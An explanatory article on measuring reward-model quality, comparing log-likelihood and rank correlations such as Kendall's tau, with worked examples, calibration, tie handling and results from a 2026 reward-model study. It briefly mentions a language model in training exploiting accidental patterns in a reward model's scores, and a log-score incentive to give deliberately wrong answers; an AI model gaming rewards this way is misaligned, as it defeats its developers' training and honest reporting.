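# Log-likelihood and rank correlation as measures of reward-model quality, and why generative judges have no log-likelihood

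## Reward models, generative judges and how they are tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores answers to a prompt so that higher scores go to the answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to choose among several answers from such a system. Both uses depend on the quality of the scores, so researchers test reward models on recorded preferences that they did not see in training, using log-likelihood and rank correlation. Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded preferences. Rank correlation measures how closely the model's ordering of the answers matches the recorded ordering. Researchers can calculate both for a reward model that outputs a number. A generative judge is a language model that writes its score or verdict as text, usually without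 giving a probability, so they can usually calculate only its rank correlation.

### What reward models are for

Most reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

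Some tasks need no reward model, because a simple rule can check a mathematical result or whether a program passes its tests. No such rule can determine whether a story is engaging, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of a task that still depends on preference data.

The other main use is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from standard tests of mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, generated 16 answers to each, and counted the top-scoring one as the response. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged and depends only on which answer scores highest. Reinforcement learning trains on the scores themselves, so their sizes matter too.

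Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how a language model in training can exploit accidental patterns in a reward model's scores instead of improving its answers. He also points out that automatic evaluation metrics do much the same job as reward models, yet researchers in the two fields seldom cite each other and use different names for the same methods.

### Preference data and held-out tests

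The simplest item of preference data is a prompt, two answers and a preference label, which records which answer is better. Researchers call the better answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". With more than two answers, the label is a ranking. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. Those labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect predictor of one person's choices would often wrongly predict another's.

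Researchers labelled later datasets more carefully. Wang and colleagues asked three to five people to compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no neutral option. They kept the three ratings closest to one another, dropped the pair if these differed by more than two points, and rounded the average. When training reward models, they left out pairs whose rounded average was zero, a tie. Agreement in the finished dataset is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because of the filtering.

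Many labels treated as human preferences come from other sources. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) built a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) sorted solutions to mathematics problems by whether they reached the expected result. When there was no expected result, the paper treated the most common result among the solutions as correct.

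*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) pairs a sound answer with one written by GPT-4 or Claude 3 that looks attractive but has a serious flaw, such as getting a fact wrong or answering a slightly different question. The label follows from how the pair was built. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches refusals with compliant answers to the same harmless or harmful prompts and uses GPT-4 to label them. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of 500 items, depending on the type of label.

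A held-out test works the same way wherever the labels come from. Researchers train the reward model on some of the labelled prompts, then compare its scores on the rest with the labels. The two sets must not overlap. The InstructGPT team split its data by user, so that no one's prompts appeared in both sets. Malik and colleagues went further by collecting mostly unpublished prompts from real chats and checking them for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. Most of their items have one right answer among four, which lowers the success rate of random guessing from 50% to 25%.

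The most common result of such a test is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model orders as the labels do.

### Three designs

A scalar reward model outputs a real number directly, through an added output layer. Papers often call it a discriminative reward model. *RRC* (2026) describes feeding the prompt and answer together into a language model, then using a linear projection to turn the internal state at the final layer into one score. The InstructGPT team removed the layer that normally predicts the next word and trained the model to output a score instead. The scores have no natural zero, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the training loss unchanged. Only the score gap, the preferred answer's score minus the other's, carries information.

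The design is fast and gives finely graded scores. Its drawback, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), is that it gives a single opaque score without an explanation and does not use the language model's ability to write.

A generative judge, also called a generative reward model or LLM-as-a-judge, usually writes a reasoning trace before its score or verdict, and a short program then extracts the result from the text. A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge takes the whole set and scores every answer in it. Usage of these terms varies. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls any judge pointwise if it gives each answer its own score, even when it takes several answers together.

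Written scores are coarse. The judge that Liu and colleagues built gives only whole numbers from 1 to 10. Its reasoning and scores can differ each time it runs, so they sample it repeatedly and add up the scores, which also gives a finer scale. Repetition doesn't help a scalar reward model, because it returns the same number every time. The order of the answers can also sway a judge, so in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran every judge twice on each pair, with the answers swapped, and averaged the two outcomes.

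The third design is a hybrid, which Liu and colleagues call semi-scalar. The model first writes a critique or a longer reasoning trace, as a judge does, and an added output layer then produces the score as a real number, as in a scalar reward model.

Benchmarks can rank all these designs together because pairwise accuracy depends only on how a model orders two answers. On 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions, Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.9% for the best general-purpose model used as a judge (Claude Opus 4.7), 78.3% for the best specially trained judge and 78.1% for the best scalar reward model. The ranking depends on the test, however, and a scalar reward model led the table that Malik and colleagues published in 2025. Neither benchmark reports a log-likelihood for the models it ranks.

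### One study with both measures

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) reports both log-likelihood and a rank correlation. It introduces a hybrid named LatentRM and tests it on held-out items from five sources. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained all three designs on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model with about four billion parameters.

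| Test set | Domain | Test items | Answers per prompt | Origin of the labels in the source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | General | 1,680 | 4 | GPT-4 scores |
| OpenMathReasoning | Mathematics | 1,679 | 2 to 8 | Match with the expected result |
| HelpSteer3 | Science and code | 480 | 2 | Human comparisons |
| WildGuard | Safety | 480 | 2 | Mostly GPT-4 labels |
| OffsetBias | Deliberately misleading answers | 480 | 2 | Construction of the pair |

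Of the test's 4,799 items, only the tenth from HelpSteer3 are based on people's own comparisons. So for most of the test, "agreement with human preferences" means agreement with GPT-4 or an answer key.

Lee and colleagues started with 80,000 items and discarded the 40% that small networks could predict best from surface features of the text alone, because they reasoned that such items teach a reward model spurious patterns. They then split the rest into training and test data at a ratio of nine to one. Since the test sets also lack the discarded items, they are probably harder than the original datasets for any model that relies on surface cues.

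The study compares four trained methods. ScalarRM is an ordinary scalar reward model that scores one answer at a time. GenerativeRM is a listwise judge that writes criteria, an evaluation of each answer and then a score from 0.0 to 10.0 for each. It is trained with reinforcement learning, using a version of Kendall's tau, the study's rank correlation, as the reward. The results also include this judge before that training, as "GenRM w/o RL".

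MultitaskRM and LatentRM are hybrids that each use two models. The first model writes a reasoning trace in the judge's format. The second, which starts as a copy of the first with a new output layer, takes the prompt, the answers and the trace as input. It computes each answer's score from its internal state just before the written score appears, so that answer's written score doesn't affect the computed one. MultitaskRM trains the first model with the same Kendall's tau reward as GenerativeRM, while LatentRM rewards it with the log-likelihood that the second model achieves using the trace.

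Unlike the hybrids, ScalarRM has no reasoning trace and does not take the competing answers into account, so the difference in their results cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

Lee and colleagues' full results on the five test sets follow. A log-likelihood closer to zero is better. Kendall's tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so 1 means a perfect order. The micro average is the mean over all test items, and the macro average is the mean of the five dataset means. Bold marks the best value in each row.

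| Measure | Test set | ScalarRM | GenRM w/o RL | GenerativeRM | MultitaskRM | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | UltraFeedback | −1.986 | – | – | −1.917 | **−1.899** |
| | OpenMathReasoning | −1.154 | – | – | −0.901 | **−0.840** |
| | HelpSteer3 | −0.436 | – | – | −0.379 | **−0.373** |
| | WildGuard | **−0.109** | – | – | −0.142 | −0.199 |
| | OffsetBias | −0.221 | – | – | −0.153 | **−0.149** |
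| | Micro average | −1.175 | – | – | −1.053 | **−1.031** |
| | Macro average | −0.781 | – | – | −0.698 | **−0.692** |
| Kendall's tau | UltraFeedback | 0.649 | 0.592 | 0.586 | 0.655 | **0.662** |
| | OpenMathReasoning | 0.606 | 0.398 | 0.541 | 0.677 | **0.685** |
| | HelpSteer3 | 0.600 | 0.506 | 0.470 | 0.706 | **0.712** |
| | WildGuard | **0.929** | 0.496 | 0.758 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| | OffsetBias | 0.807 | 0.676 | 0.702 | 0.866 | **0.887** |
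| | Micro average | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.588 | 0.706 | **0.712** |
| | Macro average | 0.718 | 0.534 | 0.611 | 0.756 | **0.759** |

Dashes in the table mark missing values. Lee and colleagues explain that log-likelihood does not apply to the generative judges because their scores are text. Kendall's tau is therefore the only measure in the table that covers all the methods, and on it the trained judge scores well below the plain scalar reward model (0.588 against 0.673 in the micro average). Reinforcement learning greatly improved the judge on mathematics and safety, but the judge's tau fell slightly on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3.

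LatentRM has the best averages on both measures, though sometimes narrowly. Its lead over MultitaskRM in tau is 0.006 in the micro average and 0.003 in the macro average. Lee and colleagues trained each method with only one random seed because of the cost of reinforcement learning. The table therefore doesn't show how much the figures would vary between training runs, and leads this small could be due to chance.

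How much of the gap between ScalarRM's log-likelihood of −1.986 on UltraFeedback and −0.109 on WildGuard comes from the quality of the model, and how much from ranking four answers instead of two? What does a tau of 0.649 count, and what happens to tied answers? On every test set, both measures rank ScalarRM, MultitaskRM and LatentRM in the same order, so when would the measures disagree? LatentRM's lead over MultitaskRM in log-likelihood is 0.022 in the micro average but only 0.006 in the macro average, so which average is the better guide? A generative judge is a language model and computes a probability for every word it writes, so why does it have no log-likelihood? Can researchers get a usable probability from an existing judge, or train a judge to provide one? Which measure better predicts how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning or best-of-n?

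## How log-likelihood is computed and what it rewards

A reward model outputs scores, but log-likelihood needs probabilities. Researchers therefore apply a link function, a formula that converts scores into preference probabilities.

### From two scores to a log-likelihood

For pairs of answers, the usual link function is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes, as Lambert explains, that each item has a hidden strength above zero and that people's choices reflect these strengths imperfectly. An item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. The score is the logarithm of the strength, so it can be any number, positive or negative. For answers A and B with scores a and b, the formula is:

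P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

A score gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 2.72.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a broader family of models, in which an answer's quality is random rather than fixed. If quality follows a Gumbel distribution (a single-peaked curve with one long tail), the formula gives the exact probability that A turns out better than B. Other distributions give other link functions, which turn the same scores into different probabilities. A log-likelihood therefore depends on both the scores and the link function.

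Suppose a reward model scores three held-out pairs and the score gaps are 2, 0.5 and −3. The negative gap means the model gave the higher score to the answer people rejected. The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer people preferred.

| Score gap | Probability given to the preference label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
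| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 |

The mean loss is 1.217, so the log-likelihood is −1.217. A model that assigned every answer a 50% probability would score better, at −0.693, even though this model ordered two of the three pairs correctly.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The product of the three probabilities, 0.026, is the probability that the model gave to all three labels together, if the pairs are independent. Exponentiating the average log-likelihood gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, 0.296, which is easier to interpret. ScalarRM's −0.436 on HelpSteer3 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 65% for the preferred answer, and LatentRM's −0.373 corresponds to 69%.

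Developers usually train scalar reward models by minimising this same loss. The held-out log-likelihood is thus the training objective, measured on new data.

### Longer rankings and ties

For rankings of more than two answers, Lee and colleagues use the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, an answer's probability is its share of the remaining strengths. For four answers with scores a, b, c and d, the probability of the order A, B, C, D is:

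exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(b) / (exp(b) + exp(c) + exp(d)) × exp(c) / (exp(c) + exp(d))

Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give a likelihood of 0.644 × 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.313 and a log-likelihood of −1.161. With only two answers there is a single choice, and the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry.

Labels often contain ties. For example, a mathematics label that only separates right solutions from wrong ones doesn't rank the solutions within each group. When a label has ties, Lee and colleagues add up the probabilities of all strict orders that fit it. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the label ties A and B above C, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.486 and the order B, A, C has a probability of 0.216, so the label has a probability of 0.702.

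This rule accepts either order for tied answers and does not require equal scores. Raising A's score from 2 to 3 moves it further from B's, yet the probability of the label increases to 0.726. When a label has only two answers and they are tied, the probabilities of the two orders add up to 1, so the log-likelihood is zero whatever the scores. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) instead counts "no preference" as half a vote for each side, which makes equal scores the best prediction and −0.693 the highest possible log-likelihood for such a pair.

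A model that gives every answer the same score makes all strict orders equally likely. Its log-likelihood is therefore the same as that of random guessing, which depends on the number of answers and on the ties. The table follows Lee and colleagues' treatment of ties.

| Label | Orders that fit the label | Guessing level |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one better | 1 of 2 | −0.693 |
| Four answers, one right and three wrong | 6 of 24 | −1.386 |
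| Four answers, two right and two wrong | 4 of 24 | −1.792 |
| Four answers in strict order | 1 of 24 | −3.178 |
| Eight answers, four right and four wrong | 576 of 40,320 | −4.248 |
| Eight answers in strict order | 1 of 40,320 | −10.605 |

Much of the difference between ScalarRM's −1.986 on UltraFeedback and its −0.109 on WildGuard therefore comes from ranking four answers instead of two. ScalarRM also does worse on UltraFeedback relative to guessing. Its score there is at most 38% of the way from the guessing level to a perfect zero (less if the labels contain ties), compared with 84% on WildGuard. The difference in the number of answers ranked also affects any average over the five test sets.

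### Proper scoring rules

A simpler measure would average the probabilities without taking logarithms. Lambert points out that maximising this average is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. The simpler measure favours exaggerated forecasts. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. A forecaster who gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while one who gives it 100% scores 0.70.

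The log score removes this incentive because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Binary Rewards*). A rule is strictly proper if every other stated confidence gives a worse expected value.

For two outcomes, the proof needs one derivative. Let p be the true probability that people prefer A, and q the probability that the forecaster states. The expected log score is:

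p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the expected score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which simplifies to (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the expected score rises while q is below p, falls once q is above it, and has its only maximum at q = p. In the example, where p is 70%, stating 70% scores −0.611 on average. Stating 90% scores −0.765, which is worse than the −0.693 for stating 50%, the answer that expresses complete ignorance.

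The main alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if people preferred A and 0 if they did not. Lower scores are better. Its expected value is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is also smallest at q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper too.

The two rules differ mainly in how they penalize extreme errors. The Brier score for two outcomes can't exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. They treat moderate errors similarly. In the three-pair example, the wrongly ordered pair accounts for 84% of the total log loss and 85% of the total Brier score. If that pair's gap were −10 instead of −3, its log loss would rise from 3.05 to 10, but its Brier score would rise only from 0.907 to almost exactly 1.

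For rankings, the log score is also easier to compute, because it uses only the probability of the order that people chose. A Brier score for several outcomes, such as the one in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), adds up a squared difference for every possible outcome, and there are 24 possible strict rankings of four answers.

The choice of scoring rule can affect the result of training. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different proper scoring rule as the reward. On 965 held-out questions, the version trained on the log score had the best log score (−0.513, against −0.519 for the Brier version), and the version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653). The main comparison used one training run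 per rule, so differences this small are weak evidence for preferring either rule.

The log score causes a more serious problem when developers combine it with another goal. Damani and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence, with one point for a correct answer plus a score for the confidence. They scored confidence with the Brier score because the log score can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher total than an honest attempt. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% scores 0 under either rule. An attempt with a 50% chance of success and a stated confidence of 50% averages 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 under the log score, but 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 under the Brier score. This problem does not affect log-likelihood as a test measure, because a held-out test of a reward model fixes the answers in advance.

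### What changes a log-likelihood

Because only the gaps between scores matter, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score can't be interpreted as a probability. A score of 3.2 doesn't indicate how likely an answer is to be correct, so a system that needs a probability, for instance to block unsafe answers, must first convert the score.

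In some settings the constant matters, and log-likelihood doesn't show when it is wrong. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that receives a reward for every step it takes on a grid. If the reward is −1 per step, the best plan is to reach the goal quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for every step, the best plan is never to reach it. Under the common assumption that people compare total rewards, both versions give identical probabilities to preferences between routes of equal length. This problem doesn't arise for language models when each complete answer receives a single score.

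Multiplying the scores changes every probability except 50%. Doubling them in the three-pair example worsens the log-likelihood from −1.217 to −2.111, and halving them improves it to −0.864. The order of the answers stays the same in both cases.

Such differences in scale occur between models of nearly equal accuracy. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 small reward models on the same 99,926 pairs, using five training objectives. Some models learned from ordinary labels and others from softened labels, which give a preference a probability such as 80% instead of treating it as certain. In all fifteen combinations of objective and softened labels, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the matching model with ordinary labels, but the average size of the score gaps fell to between 78% and 93% of that model's.

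A single confident error can also dominate the result. When a model scores the worse response in a pair much higher than the better one, the loss roughly equals the gap between the two scores. On OffsetBias, LatentRM's log-likelihood is better than MultitaskRM's by 0.004 per item, or about 2 in total over 480 items. Changing the gap on one pair from −2 to −4 would lower LatentRM's total by 1.9, almost its entire lead.

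Some researchers limit this effect by clipping extreme probabilities. Turtel and colleagues restricted their forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so none could score below about −6.9. They acknowledge that this weakens the penalty for extreme overconfidence.

Disagreement among people limits how close to zero a model's average log-likelihood can get. If 80% of people prefer A, the best possible average is −0.500, which requires giving A a probability of exactly 80%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time. If they disagreed equally often on every pair, 84% would prefer the same response each time, and no model could average better than −0.44. If they instead split evenly on 54% of the pairs and agreed completely on the rest, the limit would be −0.37. Labels that follow from how a pair was built, as in OffsetBias, don't involve this disagreement, so a model can get much closer to zero.

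### Calibration and temperature scaling

A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where it gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 80% of the time.

Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by probability, often ten, and compare the average probability in each bin with the observed frequency. The ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With preference data, if researchers entered only the probability of the preferred answer, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering every pair twice, once with each answer's probability of being preferred.

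Ordinary training can lead to overconfidence, because the loss on a pair keeps falling however large its score gap grows. Softened labels remove this pressure. Lin and colleagues show that for a label with probability t, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(t / (1 − t)). For a probability of 80%, that gap is 1.386, and any larger gap increases the loss.

Overconfidence can give a reward model a poor log-likelihood even when it orders most pairs correctly. For example, a model might order 80% of pairs correctly, with a score gap of 3 points on every pair. The Bradley-Terry formula then assigns 95.3% probability to the higher-scored response each time, and the average log-likelihood is −0.649, only slightly better than the −0.693 from guessing 50% on every pair. Dividing all the scores by 2.16 reduces the gaps to about 1.39 and the probability to 80%. The log-likelihood improves to −0.500, although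 the model still orders the same pairs incorrectly.

This correction is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, a study of language models that can decline to answer when unsure, followed the usual procedure. It tried 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50 on a separate set of development questions and kept the one with the lowest log loss. Choosing the temperature on the test items would have made the test result look slightly too good. A single temperature can correct only a general tendency, so it can't fix both overconfidence about mathematics and underconfidence about conversation in the same model.

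Calibration is only part of what a proper scoring rule measures. A model that gives 50% to every answer is perfectly calibrated when each pair is entered in both orders, but it can't tell which answer is better. The Brier score equals the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus how well the model separates likely outcomes from unlikely ones (resolution), plus its calibration error (reliability). For the model with gaps of 3 points, this is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.023 = 0.183. Temperature scaling removes the 0.023 and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

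Fitting a scale before comparing log-likelihoods is an established practice. In 2022, Knox and colleagues compared two theories of how people choose between short routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. In the first, people compare the routes' total rewards. In the second, they compare how far each route falls short of the best decisions. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, so to keep it from affecting the comparison, Knox and colleagues fitted one scale factor for each theory. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest. On 1,812 preferences from 50 people, the mean loss was 0.62 for total rewards and 0.57 for the shortfall, against 0.69 for guessing.

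*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a simpler method, computing the likelihood for each scale factor in a fixed list and taking the highest. Its authors did not learn the factor because a real reward function has many unknown parameters besides its scale, so they thought fitting the scale alone would be a poor substitute for learning a reward function.

Lee and colleagues calculate log-likelihood directly from each model's scores. LatentRM's micro-average lead of 0.144 over ScalarRM could therefore reflect both better ordering and a better scale. Fitting a temperature separately for each model would show how much each contributes.

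### How well calibrated reward models are

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2. They used the first step of the Plackett-Luce formula to convert each model's scores for a prompt's four answers into probabilities of being the best answer. They pooled the probabilities for all answers and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) with ten bins. They excluded two models whose training method produces scores that do not fit the formula, as well as the benchmark's ties category, in which several answers can be right.

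Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate, and their ranking by ECE correlated strongly with their leaderboard ranking. The correlation was strongest for safety and detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and instructions with precise, checkable requirements. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two, a small mistake can make the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether the answer is right.

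Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. A model that always gave nearly 100% to one answer would have an ECE of about half its error rate. Among models that overconfident, the more accurate ones would automatically have a lower ECE, even if none of them could distinguish easy cases from hard ones. Fitting a temperature to each model first would help check this.

The formula printed in the appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, without the exponential function that the Plackett-Luce model requires. Raw scores can be negative, and the formula would then not produce valid probabilities. The omission may be only a notation error, since the text calls the result a Plackett-Luce probability.

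Good calibration on pairs does not guarantee good calibration on longer rankings. Thies and colleagues give an example with three items where all six orders are equally likely. A hypothetical model assigns a probability of one third to each of two opposite orders and one twelfth to each of the other four. It correctly gives each item in a pair a 50% chance of ranking above the other, but its probabilities for the full rankings are wrong. Its average log-likelihood is therefore −2.023, compared with −1.792 for the correct probabilities. ECE becomes less useful as rankings get longer, because the probability of any one order is so small that even a large relative error hardly affects it. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration on pairs first and checking longer rankings only if the pairwise error is acceptable.

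## How rank correlation is computed and what it rewards

Unlike log-likelihood, rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can compute it for any model that orders answers.

### Pairwise accuracy, Kendall's tau and Spearman correlation

Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau use the same counts, but accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and tau from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, and C pairs are in the correct order and D in the wrong order, the formulas are:

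accuracy = C / (C + D)

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

It follows that tau = 2 × accuracy − 1. Random ordering gives an average accuracy of 50% and an average tau of 0.

Every prompt in HelpSteer3 has two answers, so ScalarRM's tau of 0.600 means that it ordered 80% of the pairs correctly. LatentRM's lead over MultitaskRM on the same test set, 0.712 against 0.706, amounts to only one or two pairs out of 480.

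Spearman correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. For n answers without ties, it equals 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a reward model gives them scores of 2.1, 2.6, 0.4 and −1. The model's order is B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, only A–B is in the wrong order, so the accuracy is 5/6 and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.667. A and B are each one rank off, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table compares this with other orders.

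| Model's order | Wrong pairs | Accuracy | Kendall's tau | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 83% | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 83% | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| C, B, A, D | 3 | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 50% | 0 | −0.2 |
| D, C, B, A | 6 | 0% | −1 | −1 |

Compared with the correct order A, B, C, D, the orders C, B, A, D and B, C, D, A have the same tau but different Spearman correlations. Spearman squares the rank differences, so moving A from first to last, as in the second order, lowers the correlation more than swapping A and C, as in the first.

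### What the order leaves out

Any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves all three measures unchanged. In the earlier example with score gaps of 2, 0.5 and −3, doubling the scores worsened the log-likelihood but left the accuracy at two thirds. Rank measures therefore can't detect overconfidence, but researchers can use them to compare two models without first fitting a temperature.

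The ordinary correlation between raw scores lacks this protection. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) examines how researchers test automatic metrics for machine translation, which score translations much as reward models score answers. In one of its examples, adding a single extreme point produced an ordinary correlation of 0.99, compared with a Kendall's tau of 0.82.

Rank measures also don't depend on where in the order a mistake occurs. Swapping the top two answers lowers the correlation as much as swapping the bottom two, although only the swap at the top changes which answer best-of-n picks. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives an example of four answers, A to D, whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random gives an average quality of about 0.74. A model that ranks them B, A, C, D has a tau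 of 0.667, but it picks an answer with a quality of 0.70, which is worse than the random average. A model that ranks them A, D, C, B picks the best answer even though its tau is 0.

### Ties in the scores and in the labels

Scalar reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, but judges that write scores on a short scale often do. The simplest version of Kendall's tau, called tau-a, keeps tied pairs in the denominator. A tied pair then counts as zero, halfway between a correct pair (1) and a wrong one (−1). The more common tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties:

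tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the labels, and T₂ is the number tied only in the model's scores. Pairs tied in both do not enter the formula. If a judge gives answers A to D scores of 8, 8, 6 and 5, it orders five of the six pairs correctly and ties the other. Its tau-a is 5/6 = 0.833, and its tau-b is 5/√(5 × 6) = 0.913.

Tied labels limit the tau-b of a model whose scores have no ties. Suppose two of four solutions to a mathematics problem are right and two are wrong. A scalar reward model that ranks both right solutions above both wrong ones makes no mistake, but its tau-b is only 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.816 because it separates solutions that the labels tie. A judge that writes scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 gets a tau-b of 1. With one right solution and three wrong ones, the limit for a model without ties is 0.707.

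If the OpenMathReasoning labels only separate right solutions from wrong ones, LatentRM's tau of 0.685 there may be closer to the best possible value than its 0.712 on HelpSteer3. Lee and colleagues used tau-b as the judge's training reward but do not specify how they treated ties in the test. They instructed the judge to rank responses in a strict order and to give near-ties slightly different scores, such as 7.9 and 8.1. A judge that follows this instruction has the same limit as a scalar reward model.

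When a prompt has only two answers and a judge ties them, tau-b is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers then need a convention for handling these ties, and their choice can greatly change the result. The table shows a judge that orders 70% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and ties the other 20%, with no ties in the labels.

| Treatment of tied pairs | Calculation | Tau | Equivalent accuracy |
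|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | (70 − 10) / 80 | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| Counted as zero | (70 − 10) / 100 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Counted as wrong | (70 − 30) / 100 | 0.40 | 70% |

A judge that never ties and orders 80% of pairs correctly also gets 0.60. Counting ties as zero treats the two judges as equally good, which is reasonable if a coin toss settles each tie when the judge is in use. On average, half of the tied 20% would then be ordered correctly, for a total of 80%. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the equivalent rule to accuracy by counting a tie as half correct.

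Lee and colleagues seem to have left some items out of their averages. If each of 480 pairs counts as 1, 0 or −1, the average can round to 0.806 or 0.808, but not to the 0.807 they report for ScalarRM on OffsetBias. The 0.470 they report for the trained judge on HelpSteer3 is also impossible. They may have dropped items whose correlation was undefined, which would make a judge with many ties look better than it is.

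Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a translation metric called Metric-X into a small number of equal bands. The average tau-b rose by a large margin, although rounding had only removed information. Translations with close scores, which are the hardest to order, became tied. Where all the translations of a text segment had the same score, tau-b was undefined and the segment dropped out of the average.

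The same problem affected the results of a 2022 competition between translation metrics. On English–German translations, a metric called MaTESe had a tau-b of 0.281, ahead of Metric-X with 0.270. However, MaTESe's average covered only 773 segments, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 segments, Metric-X scored 0.296, ahead of MaTESe.

Counting ties as wrong creates the opposite bias. GEMBA-GPT-4, a metric that uses GPT-4 to produce scores, tied 70% of the English–German pairs. It ranked first of 18 metrics under tau-b, but fifteenth under an older version of tau that counts a tied score as a wrong ordering. Under that older version, breaking MaTESe's ties at random would have raised its result from −0.459 to about 0.15, even though random choices add no information about quality.

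### Giving credit for correct ties

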